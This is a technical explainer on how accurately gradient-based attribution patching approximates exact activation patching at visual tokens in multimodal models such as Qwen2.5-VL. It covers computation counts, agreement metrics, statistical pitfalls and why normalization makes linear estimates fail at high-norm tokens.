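# How well gradient attribution matches exact activation patching on visual tokens in multimodal models

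## Exact patching, its gradient estimate, and the cost of thousands of visual tokens

Activation patching tests how a neural network's output depends on a single internal vector. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one chosen respect, copies the vector from one run into the other, lets the network finish its computation, and records how much the output changes. A large change means that the vector carried something the output depends on. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations, use the method to find where a language model stores a fact or tracks a name. Some call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation. The term exact patching distinguishes it from attribution patching, which estimates the result from a gradient instead of copying the vector.

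Each exact patch requires another run of the model. That is manageable for a fifteen-word sentence, but an image can fill thousands of input positions. Researchers who want to know which positions matter, and at which layer, therefore have good reason to estimate the effects from gradients instead. However, they can't assume that the two methods agree, especially at the few visual positions whose activations are very different from the others.

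### From pixels to visual tokens

Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open vision-language models that Alibaba released in January 2025, feeds images into a language model in the usual way. This section's arithmetic uses the 7-billion-parameter version as its example. That version consists of a vision encoder, a small merging network and a language model.

The model cuts an image of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 80 rows of 80, or 6,400 patches. The vision encoder, a transformer with 32 layers, turns each patch into a vector and lets the patches exchange information. Four of the layers let every patch draw on every other, while the other layers limit the exchange to small windows to save computation. The merging step then concatenates the vectors of four adjacent patches and passes the result through a two-layer network, as *Counting Circuits* (2026), an interpretability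 study of visual reasoning, describes for this model. That network also does the projection, giving its output the width the language model expects, 3,584 numbers. The result is 1,600 visual tokens, one for each square of 28 by 28 pixels.

Each visual token corresponds to one square of the image, but it may also hold information about other squares because the encoder has already mixed information across the whole image. Patching a visual token therefore replaces the content at one position in the sequence, which is not the same as changing that square in the image itself.

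The 1,600 visual tokens then go between the tokens of the surrounding text, and the language model processes the whole sequence in 28 layers. Each token has its own vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it back, so the vector at the last layer is the sum of the original embedding and every layer's output.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. For each token, the layer forms a query and compares it with a key from that token and from every earlier one. Softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer uses these weights to add up the tokens' value vectors. A feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes each position separately. Before each of these two steps, the layer normalizes the vector at each position by rescaling it to a standard size. As a result, a vector's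 direction matters more than its length, and the same addition has a much larger effect on a short vector than on a long one. At the end, the model converts the last position's vector into one number, called a logit, for each entry in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable that entry is as the next token.

Each token in the language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the question follows the image, its tokens can attend to the visual tokens, but not the reverse. A visual token can therefore affect the answer only through the attention of later positions.

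In Qwen models since Qwen2-VL, the number of visual tokens increases in small steps with image size, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). The model card from Alibaba's Qwen team lists a default range of 4 to 16,384 visual tokens per image, well above the example's 1,600 at the upper end. It also suggests an optional cap of 1,280 tokens to save computation. That cap would shrink the example image to 980 pixels on a side and reduce its count to 1,225 tokens, so it is worth checking whether the cap was used before comparing token positions across experiments.

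### Two runs and one replaced vector

Suppose one photograph shows a red car, a second shows the same scene with a blue car, and the question asks for the car's colour. The run on the original photograph is the clean run and the run on the altered one is the corrupted run. Both images must have the same size, so that position 700 in one run corresponds to position 700 in the other. (How to alter an image well is a harder matter than it looks.)

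The experiment needs a single number, the score, to summarise the output. A common choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than the alternatives. A patch that only makes the model more likely to name some colour raises both logits and leaves their difference unchanged. The logit difference is also a nearly linear function of the residual stream, whereas a probability grows exponentially with the logit, so the same contribution of +2 can add one percentage point or forty, depending on the starting probability. They also warn that a patch that just damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

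The run that receives the patch is the base run. Write a for its activation at the chosen layer and position, and a + δ for the activation at the same place in the other run. The vector δ is the patch difference. With everything else in the base run's input fixed, the score is a function M of this one activation, and exact patching measures

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a).

The experimenter runs the other input once and saves its activations. They then run the base input up to the chosen layer, replace a with a + δ, run the remaining layers, and subtract the old score from the new one. To test another position, they start again from the unmodified base run.

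Attribution patching replaces the rerun with a straight line. The gradient of M at a, written ∇M(a), is a list of slopes, one per coordinate of the activation; each slope gives the rate at which the score changes when that coordinate alone moves a little from its value in the base run. Multiplying every slope by the corresponding coordinate of δ and adding up the products gives

estimate = ∇M(a) · δ.

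Suppose a has two coordinates, with value (1, 2) in one run and (1.5, 1) in the other, so δ = (0.5, −1). If the gradient is (2, 0.3), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.7. If the rerun gives a change of 0.6, the error, defined as the true effect minus the estimate, is −0.1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the same convention. If M were linear in a, the error would be zero for every δ.

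The gradient estimate saves computation because a single backward pass gives ∇M(a) at every position of every layer. Backpropagation works from the score back towards the input and computes the gradient at each activation along the way. Each position then needs only one sum over 3,584 products. According to Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the technique under this name, the whole method takes two forward passes, one on each input, and one backward pass on the base run.

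Nanda also points out that linear estimates conveniently add up, so the estimate for replacing all the car's tokens at one layer is the sum of the estimates for the individual tokens. True effects may not add up, because two patches can reinforce each other or overlap in their effects. A heat map that sums estimates over an object therefore assumes that the tokens' effects are additive, as well as that each token's estimate is accurate.

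### Patching in both directions

Either run can be the base run, and the choice changes what the experiment measures. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether that activation is enough to restore the clean answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, or noising, tests whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary for the clean answer.

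They explain the difference with logic gates. If a later component needs both A and B, restoring A alone in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still wrong, but breaking A alone in the clean run does have an effect. If either A or B is enough, restoring A has an effect and breaking it does not. The second case is easy to imagine with images. If the car covers fifty visual tokens and each carries its colour, turning one blue in the clean run leaves forty-nine red, so a noising sweep may show no effect for any single token.

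The gradient estimate also depends on the direction of the patch. Reversing the direction flips the sign of the patch difference, but it also means the gradients come from a different run, so the two estimates generally differ in more than sign. Published work uses both directions. Nanda's post patches into the corrupted run, as does *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026), which applies both methods to robot-control models with a vision-language model at their core. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of attribution patching in language models, patches into the clean run. A fair test compares the estimate with an exact patch into the same run, because otherwise a disagreement may come from the direction rather than the gradient.

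### Counting the runs

The language model of Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers. Patching the residual stream of each of the 1,600 visual tokens at the start of each layer takes 1,600 × 28 = 44,800 patched runs. Gradient attribution estimates all of these effects with two forward passes and one backward pass.

That comparison somewhat overstates the computation exact patching needs. A patch at layer 20 changes nothing in layers 1 to 19, so an experimenter who has saved the base run's activations can start at layer 20. Averaged over the 28 starting points, a patch needs 14.5 layers of computation, and the full sweep is equivalent to 23,200 complete forward passes through the language model. The vision encoder doesn't need to run again. Because attention is one-way, a patch also leaves every earlier position unchanged. When the image is near the front of the prompt and a short question follows it,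 this roughly halves the computation, to about 12,000 passes. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, which makes attribution patching equivalent to four forward passes, so exact patching still takes about 3,000 times as much computation.

Other choices of image, model or component shift the count a good deal:

| What the sweep patches | Visual tokens × places per token | Patched runs |
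|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, 1,120-pixel image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1,600 × 28 | 44,800 |
| Output of each attention head, same image and model | 1,600 × 784 | 1,254,400 |
| Residual stream, largest image under the default settings, same model | 16,384 × 28 | 458,752 |
| Residual stream, 1,120-pixel image, Qwen3-VL-2B | 1,225 × 28 | 34,300 |

The second row follows from the 28 attention heads in every layer of the 7B model, each of which computes its own attention weights. Still finer components, such as neurons, are too numerous to sweep exhaustively. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

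The computation in the first row is slow but feasible. A machine that completes five patched runs a second would get through 44,800 in two and a half hours, even without the savings, but would need ten days for a hundred image pairs. A laboratory can therefore run exact patching on a modest set of images, enough to check the gradient against it, but would not want to do so routinely. The long running time is also a reason to screen positions first, ranking them by the gradient estimate and patching only the highest ones exactly.

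Kramár and colleagues did not test that case. They studied small components, such as neurons and the parts of attention heads. They noted that a faster method might be useful for whole residual streams when the context is long, but left this to later work. A prompt with 1,600 visual tokens is that long, but the gradient estimate is hard to rely on there because Nanda found it good for small pieces, such as head outputs, and bad for the full residual stream.

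Newer models also change what patching a visual token does. Qwen3-VL keeps the same three parts and still merges patches two by two, but its patches measure 16 pixels on a side in the 2B version, according to *ReLoop-UME* (2026), a paper on multimodal retrieval. Each token therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels, which gives the 1,225 in the table. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a more important change called DeepStack, which takes features from three levels of the vision encoder and adds them to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that these additions use the same grid of positions and bring no extra tokens. However, they give image information a second route into the language model. If an experimenter replaces a visual token at the start of layer 1 but leaves the additions alone,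 the result mixes two images, because features of the base image are still added afterwards. The gradient estimate for the same patch also holds those features fixed, so the two methods can still be compared, but a small effect may be weak evidence about whether the model used that part of the image.

### The tokens under suspicion

Some tokens are high-norm tokens, whose activation vectors are far longer than those of most tokens in the same layer, often because of a massive activation, a single coordinate orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Others are attention sinks, which receive much of the attention but carry little content relevant to the question. Some vision transformers also have register tokens, extra positions that the network can use as scratch space instead of ordinary image patches. Replacing any of these tokens can produce a very large δ or shift attention weights on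 which many later positions depend. In both cases, the slope at the starting point may predict the final score poorly.

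## Measures of disagreement and what each one hides

An image of 1,600 visual tokens may contain only a handful of high-norm tokens or attention sinks. If the gradient estimate fails on those few and works everywhere else, agreement computed over all 1,600 can still look excellent. Two researchers could correctly report agreements of 0.99 and zero from the same data if one included all the tokens and the other only those few.

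### Correlation, recovery and the size of the error

For one image pair and one layer, with tokens numbered from 1 to n, Tᵢ is the true effect of token i and Gᵢ is its gradient estimate. The error is Tᵢ − Gᵢ.

Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line when a researcher plots the estimates against the true effects:

r = Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)(Gᵢ − Ḡ) / √(Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)² × Σ(Gᵢ − Ḡ)²),

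where T̄ and Ḡ are the means. Any upward-sloping line gives a value of 1. An estimate that comes to exactly half of every true effect therefore has a perfect Pearson correlation, and so does one that is too high by the same amount everywhere. Tokens far from the mean also carry most of the weight in these sums, so a single token with a huge effect can settle the result.

Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, and so tests whether the estimate puts the tokens in the right order. For patching it makes sense to rank by absolute size, since a token that strongly lowers the score matters as much as one that raises it. If there are no ties and dᵢ is the difference between token i's two ranks, the formula reduces to

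ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall correlation tests the order pair by pair. With C pairs of tokens that both methods put in the same order and D pairs that they put in opposite orders,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

A Kendall value is easy to convert into the share of pairs that two methods order differently. Zhang and Wang report values from 0.35 to 0.72 in language models and describe the ranking as strong, but at 0.35 the two methods order nearly a third of all pairs differently. Neither rank correlation gives extra weight to the top of the list, where a researcher looking for important tokens needs the order to be right.

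Top-k recovery looks only there:

recovery = (number of tokens in both top-k lists) / k.

Picking k of n tokens at random would recover k/n of the top k on average, which is 0.6% for the top 10 of 1,600 tokens but 25% for the top 400. A top-k overlap score is therefore hard to interpret unless k and n are reported with it.

Sign agreement is the share of tokens for which Tᵢ and Gᵢ have the same sign. It shows whether the estimate gets the direction of the effects right, but a token with an effect of 0.0001 counts as much as one with an effect of 4. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) avoids this by counting signs only within the top k. It calls top-k recovery "feature agreement". Its sign agreement counts a token only if it is in both top-k lists with the same sign, and its rank agreement counts a token only if it holds the same position in both lists. *Reckoning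 with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives the formulas and contrasts these top-k measures with rank correlation and pairwise agreement, which use every feature.

The remaining measures concern the size of the errors. Mean absolute error,

MAE = Σ|Tᵢ − Gᵢ| / n,

is in the units of the score, usually logits, and answers how far off a typical estimate is. It shrinks when a larger image adds background tokens with no effect, even if the estimate does no better on the tokens that matter. Dividing by the summed true effects instead of by n removes that problem:

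relative error = Σ|Tᵢ − Gᵢ| / Σ|Tᵢ|.

This is the total error as a share of the total effect. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, a follow-up to Zhang and Wang's paper, report both. Many small errors can still outweigh one serious one, so Zhang and Wang use as their main measure the error on the k largest true effects, with k = 5:

top-k error = (mean of |Tᵢ − Gᵢ| over the k tokens with the largest |Tᵢ|) / (largest Tᵢ − smallest Tᵢ).

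The average error over important tokens measures how accurate the estimate is on those tokens. It misses false positives because it leaves out tokens with no true effect, even when their estimates are huge.

### One missed sink among a thousand tokens

Suppose the estimate ranks n tokens perfectly, except that it puts the most important one, a sink, last. Every other token then moves up one place. The sink's rank is off by n − 1 and the other n − 1 tokens are each off by 1, so the squared differences add up to

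(n − 1)² + (n − 1) = n(n − 1).

Since n(n² − 1) = n(n − 1)(n + 1), Spearman's formula gives

ρ = 1 − 6n(n − 1) / (n(n − 1)(n + 1)) = 1 − 6/(n + 1).

For Kendall, the only pairs in the wrong order are the n − 1 pairs that include the sink. Each moves from C to D and so lowers the numerator by 2, which gives

τ = 1 − 2(n − 1) / (n(n − 1)/2) = 1 − 4/n.

Suppose the estimate ranks the most important of 1,000 tokens last and keeps the others in the correct order. Spearman is still 0.994 and Kendall 0.996, and both get closer to 1 as the number of tokens grows, even though the mistake is the same. Top-1 recovery is 0, but top-10 recovery is 0.9, because the estimate's top ten are the tokens that truly rank 2nd to 11th. Rank agreement is the only strict measure that exaggerates the error. It is 0 at k = 10 because all nine shared tokens have moved by one place.

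The other measures require actual effect sizes. In this example, the sink's true effect is 4 and its estimate is just above zero. The other 999 effects are evenly spaced between 0 and 0.02, and their estimates are exact. A second set of estimates is right about the sink but shuffles the other 999 values at random. The table gives the results for both sets, with the last column averaged over shuffles.

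| Measure | Only the sink is wrong | Only the sink is right |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | −0.01 | 0.998 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.994 | 0.003 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.996 | 0.002 |
| Sign agreement, all tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Top-1 recovery | 0 | 1 |
| Top-10 recovery | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.0040 | 0.0067 |
| Error relative to summed true effects | 29% | 48% |
| Error on the five largest effects | 20% | 0.2% |

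Pearson and Spearman correlations lead to opposite conclusions in both columns, so if a paper reports only one, readers can't tell which kind of failure occurred. The 20% in the last row also makes the failure look less serious than it is, because missing the only token that matters can't raise that figure much above 1/k, and 20% is well within the range that Zhang and Wang found for ordinary attribution patching in language models.

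A milder version of the same failure occurs in GPT-2. Zhang and Wang describe an attention head that ranks 7th of 144 by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, because the estimate is 4.4 times too small. Attribution patching still recovered 95% of the top 20 heads on that task. Average error can also improve while recovery gets worse. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a learned rule to choose which components to measure with exact patching. The rule lowered mean absolute error by 11%, but recovery of the ten largest effects fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

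Kramár and colleagues measure more directly how much extra work a bad ranking causes. They run exact patching on components in order of estimated importance and count how many patches it takes to find the x most important ones. They then divide by x, the number needed if the true order were known, and take a geometric mean of these ratios over x with weight 1/x. In the example, finding even the single most important token takes all 1,000 patches, and the weighted mean is about 42. They also plot each component's true rank against its estimated rank. On such a plot, the missed sink would be one point in a far corner, easy to see despite the 0.994.

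### Errors by norm, patch difference and true effect

An overall figure can hide cases where the estimate fails by averaging them with cases where it works. Wulff and Cangelosi found that attribution patching was close to exact patching in one of two robot-control models but not in the other. Within a single image, the estimate may similarly fail on high-norm tokens while working on the rest.

To test this, a researcher can sort the tokens into bins and report the error and recovery for each bin. Recovery within a bin is redefined as the share of the bin's tokens from the true top k that the estimate also places in its top k for the whole image. In the 1,000-token example with k = 10, recovery is 0 out of 1 for a bin containing only the sink and 9 out of 9 for the rest.

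Binning by the length of the base run's activation, ‖a‖, shows whether the estimate is worse on high-norm tokens, but not why. A high-norm token may have nearly the same vector in both runs. The patch then changes little, and the estimate may be accurate for that reason alone.

Binning by the length of the patch difference, ‖δ‖, tests one possible cause of disagreement, that a linear approximation gets less accurate the further the patch moves from the starting point. Because each layer normalizes the activation before using it, it is also worth binning by the relative length, ‖δ‖/‖a‖. A difference of length 20 is 40% of an ordinary activation of length 50 but only 2% of a high-norm one of length 1,000. Both lengths are available after two forward passes, so they can also help decide which tokens to patch exactly.

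Binning tokens by the size of their true effect shows whether the errors fall on the tokens that matter. It requires exact results for every token, so it can evaluate a screening method but can't guide one. It can also make an estimate that is right on average look biased. Suppose the estimate is 1 for every token and the true effect is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The top bin then contains only underestimates and the bottom bin only overestimates. A claim that gradients underestimate important tokens is more convincing if they also underestimate the average effect among tokens with similar estimates.

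The bin boundaries matter too. Zhang and Wang divide their components into quartiles, both by ‖δ‖ and by true effect. If five of 1,000 tokens had high norms, the top quartile by norm would hold 250 tokens, 98% of them ordinary, and averaging would again hide the failure. A threshold, for example ten times the layer's median norm, puts the high-norm tokens in a separate bin.

### Few sinks per image, and tokens that err together

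The drawback of such a bin is that it holds very few tokens. Suppose the estimate finds all seven important sinks in a small test. Confidence intervals are usually computed with the bootstrap, which redraws the data with replacement many times and recomputes the result. Here every redraw gives zero misses, so the interval has zero width. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, ran into this problem when none of seven attempts changed a model's refusal to an answer. The rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound at 3/n after zero events in n trials, gives 0.43 for seven. That approximation is loose for so few trials, but the exact binomial bound is still 0.35. An estimate that finds all seven sinks could therefore still have a miss rate of one in three. Lowering the bound to 5% takes about 60 sinks without a miss.

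These sinks should come from many images, because tokens from the same image are not independent. They share two runs, one output score and one backward pass, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues saw this with neurons in the language model Gemma-2-9B. At least three quarters of the errors had the same sign in 43% to 51% of prompt-layer combinations, depending on the task. With 14,336 neurons per layer, this would almost never happen if the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

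Even weak dependence between errors matters when each image has many tokens. If the errors of any two tokens from the same image have correlation c, and each image has m tokens, the variance of the average error is 1 + (m − 1)c times what it would be for independent tokens. For twenty images with 1,600 tokens each and c = 0.05, this factor is about 81, so the average over all 32,000 tokens is only as precise as an average over about 395 independent ones. A bootstrap that resamples tokens would produce an interval about nine times too narrow.

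The remedy is to resample images. A researcher draws 20 images with replacement, takes all the tokens of each, recomputes the measure, repeats this 1,000 times and reports the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. If several image pairs are edits of one photograph, the photograph should be the unit of resampling. Zhang and Wang resample prompts in the same way. Their estimates of the average benefit of a correction stabilized after 10 to 15 prompts, but that average uses every attention head on every prompt. A bin that holds one or two tokens per image will need many more images.

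Fine binning also produces many confidence intervals. Twenty-eight layers, four bins and three ways of binning give 336 intervals, and at the 95% level about 17 of them would miss the true value by chance. Zhang and colleagues faced 360 comparisons and widened each interval to allow for them. Even with 20,000 resamples, this left fewer than two resamples beyond each end of an interval, so the endpoints depended on a couple of extreme values. It is better to choose a few comparisons in advance, such as high-norm tokens against the rest at three layers.

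### When the exact result is unreliable

All of these measures use exact patching as the ground truth. It is exact in that it uses no linear approximation, but its results can still be mostly noise.

Most visual tokens probably have almost no effect on the answer to a specific question. Suppose that 100 of 1,600 tokens have real effects and the estimate gets all of them right, while the other 1,500 have effects so small that their measured ranks are random. The average Spearman correlation is then

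1 − 1,500(1,500² − 1) / (1,600(1,600² − 1)) ≈ 0.18,

and sign agreement is about 53%. Top-10 recovery is perfect. A low rank correlation over all tokens is therefore weak evidence against the gradient, just as a high one was weak evidence for it.

A researcher can measure the noise by repeating part of the exact sweep with a different batch size, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The correlation between the two exact sweeps is roughly the highest agreement any estimate could reach. Rank correlation and sign agreement are worth reporting only for tokens whose effects exceed the noise. Dividing each token's error by its own effect or estimate is also unreliable when the divisor is close to zero. Zhang and Wang, whose reliability score divides by the estimate, use absolute error bounds in that case.

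Low numerical precision is one source of this noise. Language models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, its numbers are 0.125 apart. If the model outputs its logits in this format, a token that should move a logit from 20 to 20.01 will appear to have no effect. Exact patching is particularly vulnerable to this because, unlike the gradient estimate, it subtracts two nearly equal scores. For very small effects, the gradient estimate may be more accurate than exact patching. High-norm tokens have a further problem. Between 1,024 and 2,048 the spacing is 8, so the patch difference for a massive activation of that size may be largely rounding error.

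Zhang and colleagues computed their reference in 32-bit precision, and for the attention heads they also switched off TF32, a faster Nvidia mode that keeps fewer digits in matrix multiplications. They then checked the neuron results by recomputing only the final readout in 64-bit precision. On one Gemma task, this lowered the 95% interval for the benefit of their correction from 14.7–20.1% to 7.2–13.1%. The intervals don't overlap, so the precision of the last step mattered more than the choice of prompts. An experiment on visual tokens in bfloat16 would start from a much noisier reference.

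A saturated output causes a different fault. If the model is already certain of its answer, a patch that should make it more certain can't raise the score much further. Reblitz-Richardson patched harmful content into Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the change in how strongly it refused. The changes were erratic in sign, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31, whereas OLMo-3-7B showed a clear effect of −0.083. The patch was working in Llama, despite results that looked like a code bug, because it consistently moved a second output, the model's moral judgment of the request. The refusal score did not respond consistently because the model already refused 83% to 100% of the time. The interval for the ratio of interest ran from −2.3 to 4.9, and a calculation from saved results showed that no feasible number of examples would narrow it enough. This evidence comes from one research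 programme, and each of the faults it describes appeared in only one or two models.

The check also works well for images. When the question comes after the image, the visual tokens' activations don't depend on the question, so a researcher can apply exactly the same patch under a second question about the same object. If the patch has a coherent effect under the second question but an erratic one under the original, the original score is probably saturated. The better remedy is to choose image pairs for which the model's answer isn't already near certain, for instance by making the car's colour less obvious.

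The patching code should also be tested for simple errors. Replacing a token's activation with itself should change nothing. Replacing the activations at all positions of one layer should reproduce the other run's score, though in Qwen3-VL this holds only from the fourth layer on, after DeepStack's last addition.

### Why position 700 is not the same place twice

Averaging by token position can reduce noise for text prompts that share a template, because the fifth token plays the same role in every prompt. The 700th visual token, however, may show a car in one photograph and sky in the next. Its location also changes with image size. In the 1,120-pixel example it lies near the centre, in row 18 and column 20 of a 40-by-40 grid, while in a 980-pixel image it lies at the right edge, in row 20 and column 35 of a 35-by-35 grid. A map averaged over images by position therefore mostly shows where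 photographers put their subjects, not which content matters. It may still be useful for finding sinks that always occur in the same corner.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in text. Circuit discovery searches for the small part of a model that performs a task, and many methods score each connection between components by summing its estimates over all positions. Positive and negative estimates can cancel in this sum. In GPT-2 small, the top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between this sum and a sum of absolute scores, compared with 3.9% between different subsets of the data under a single method. Summing also favours a connection with a small effect at many positions over one with a large effect at a single position. Replacing the sum with the maximum changed the top 1% by 17.5%.

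Their solution is a schema, which divides each prompt into spans by meaning. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both belong to the subject span, even though they differ in length. For each prompt they add up the scores within a span, and then they average over prompts:

span score = (1 / number of prompts) × Σ over prompts (Σ of the scores within the span).

In two language models and three tasks, this gave a better trade-off between circuit size and how faithfully the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour.

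The image counterpart would be regions such as the car, the road and the sky, which a segmentation model could mark. But the schemas assume that a span consists of consecutive tokens, and an object that covers ten rows of an image is split into ten separate parts of the sequence. The sum also grows with the number of tokens, so a car photographed up close would score higher than the same car far away. More importantly, the sum for the sky would hide a single sink within it. The researcher needs to move high-norm tokens from the regions into their own group before computing any sums.

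The averaging also has to be the same for both methods. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect over prompt pairs, but for the estimate they take absolute values before averaging, so opposite effects don't cancel. A component with an effect of +1 on half the pairs and −1 on the other half then has a true contribution of 0 and an estimated contribution of 1, even if the gradient is exactly right on every pair. Averaging can also hide errors. If the estimate is 0.5 too high on one image and 0.5 too low on the next, its average over the two is exactly right. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the error of the average effect separately from the average error per prompt. For visual tokens, the error per image is the relevant one, because the question is usually which parts of a particular image the model used.

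Pooling all tokens from all images into a single correlation can also mislead. If the effects in one image are ten times as large as in another, the correlation can be high even when the estimate ranks the tokens within each image at random. Zhang and colleagues compute the error within each layer, then average over the layers of each prompt, then over prompts. The same procedure suits images, with the average reported alongside the number of high-norm tokens the estimate missed in each image.

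## Why the estimate should fail on some large activations

The error of attribution patching depends on how far the patch moves the activation and how much the slope of the score changes along the way. At high-norm tokens and attention sinks, the slope can change a lot because normalization and softmax are nearly flat in some places and steep in others. Examples with two coordinates or one attention weight show this, and they also show that some large activations should not cause a problem.

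### The slope at the start and the average slope

Suppose we apply the patch gradually, so that the activation is a + tδ as t goes from 0 to 1, and let g(t) = M(a + tδ) be the score at t. The true effect, g(1) − g(0), equals the average slope g′(t) over the path. The estimate is the slope at the start, g′(0), so its error is the difference between that slope and the average.

If the slope changes at a constant rate, its average differs from its starting value by half of the total change. Written out for the activation, this gives

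true effect = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + R.

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope for coordinate i changes as coordinate j moves. The leading error is half of δᵀHδ, which is the sum of δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ over all pairs of coordinates. The remainder R accounts for any change in the curvature along the path.

Zhang and Wang prove that |R| is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L is the maximum rate at which H changes along the path. The exact error is the integral of (1 − t)g″(t) from 0 to 1. Replacing g″(t) with g″(0) gives ½δᵀHδ. This replacement is off by at most Lt‖δ‖³ at each t, so |R| is at most L‖δ‖³ times the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6.

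Halving δ halves the estimate but cuts the leading error term to a quarter. A patch between two very similar images should therefore be easier to estimate than one between unrelated images, even at the same token.

The off-diagonal entries of H matter as much as the diagonal ones. If the score is the product of two coordinates, M = a₁a₂, and a patch changes them from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the true effect is 1. The linear estimate is 0 because both slopes are zero at the start, and the second-order term ½δᵀHδ accounts for the difference. Nanda describes this failure in terms of features. A linear estimate captures the effect of each feature alone but misses effects that occur only when features are combined. Patching a whole residual-stream vector replaces many features at once, so the estimate can miss many such interactions.

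Zhang and Wang checked their bound on attention heads, estimating L from three points on each path. The bound held for 82% of head–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Three points give only a lower limit for L, so the exceptions don't contradict the proof. In GPT-2, the exceptions were concentrated in the first layer, where the median L was 0.065, compared with 0.0001 in the last. This may be because early activations go through more nonlinear steps, though Gemma showed no clear trend with depth.

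The curvature also comes mostly from those later steps. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of MLP neurons' own nonlinear function with the curvature of the final score. The final score's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. An experimenter therefore can't judge the estimate's error from the patched component alone.

### Why normalization is flat at a long vector

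The language model in Qwen2.5-VL uses root-mean-square normalization. For a vector x with d coordinates, rms(x) = ‖x‖/√d, and the layer computes

y = γ ⊙ x / rms(x),

where γ holds one learned gain per coordinate and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. (Real implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes no difference here.)

A small change δ moves the numerator by δ, but it also changes the length in the denominator. To first order the length grows by u · δ, where u = x/‖x‖ is the direction of x. The quotient rule then gives

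change in y ≈ γ ⊙ (δ − (u · δ)u) / rms(x).

The bracket is δ with its component along x removed. Moving along x doesn't change y, because normalization cancels any change in length. Moving perpendicular to x changes y by an amount inversely proportional to x's norm. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, prove that the layer's derivative can't magnify any change by more than the largest gain divided by rms(x).

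For an example simple enough to check by hand, let the score be x₂/‖x‖, the second coordinate of a two-dimensional vector x divided by the length of x. The slope of the score is −x₁x₂/‖x‖³ in the first coordinate and x₁²/‖x‖³ in the second.

If the base run has the large activation, x = (100, 1), and we patch in (1, 1), the score rises from 0.010 to 0.707, a true effect of 0.697. The slope for the first coordinate at the starting point is only −0.0001 and the patch difference is (−99, 0), so the estimate is 0.0099, which is 70 times too small.

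Reversing the patch gives a true effect of −0.697. The slope for the first coordinate at (1, 1) is −0.354, and the patch difference is (99, 0), so the estimate is −35. This is 50 times too large, and it is impossible because the score always stays between −1 and 1.

### Length and direction in one formula

The same calculation works for any score that is a fixed weighted sum of the normalized coordinates. Let s be the score before the patch and s′ the score after it, r = ‖a + δ‖/‖a‖ the ratio of the new length to the old, and θ the angle between the two vectors. The gradient at a is perpendicular to a, so only the new vector contributes to its product with δ, and

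true effect = s′ − s,

estimate = r(s′ − s cos θ).

When the large activation appears only in the base run, r and the estimate are both close to zero. When it appears only in the other run, both are very large. Neither error depends on the size of the true effect, so an experimenter who looks only at the estimates would conclude that the token is unimportant in the first case and extremely important in the second.

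The estimate can also fail when the lengths are equal (r = 1), in which case the error is −s(1 − cos θ). If a patch at the last position takes a logit difference from −3 to 3 and cos θ is 0.5, the true effect is 6 and the estimate is 4.5. Kramár and colleagues give this as the likely problem with patching large components, whose values in the two runs tend to be similar in length but may point in quite different directions. It also helps explain why residual-stream estimates weren't nearly perfect close to the output, where Nanda had expected them to be because little besides normalization remains.

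He suggests treating the length in the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient. This gives rs′ − s, which is exact when the two lengths are equal but misses any effect of the length itself. In the two-coordinate example, the patch changes only x₁, which affects the score only through the length, so the estimate is zero in both directions. This would at least prevent the false alarm of −35, but the method would then miss the token in both directions. There is also reason to doubt that normalization is the main source of error for ordinary tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that removing it from GPT-2 Small did not make the gradient estimate more accurate.

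### When both runs hold the large activation

If the large coordinate is nearly the same in both runs, the patch hardly changes the length or the direction. For example, patching (100, 1) to (100, 3) has a true effect of 0.01999 and an estimated effect of 0.02000, an error of 0.05%. The slope is as shallow as before, but the estimate is accurate because the slope stays shallow throughout the patch.

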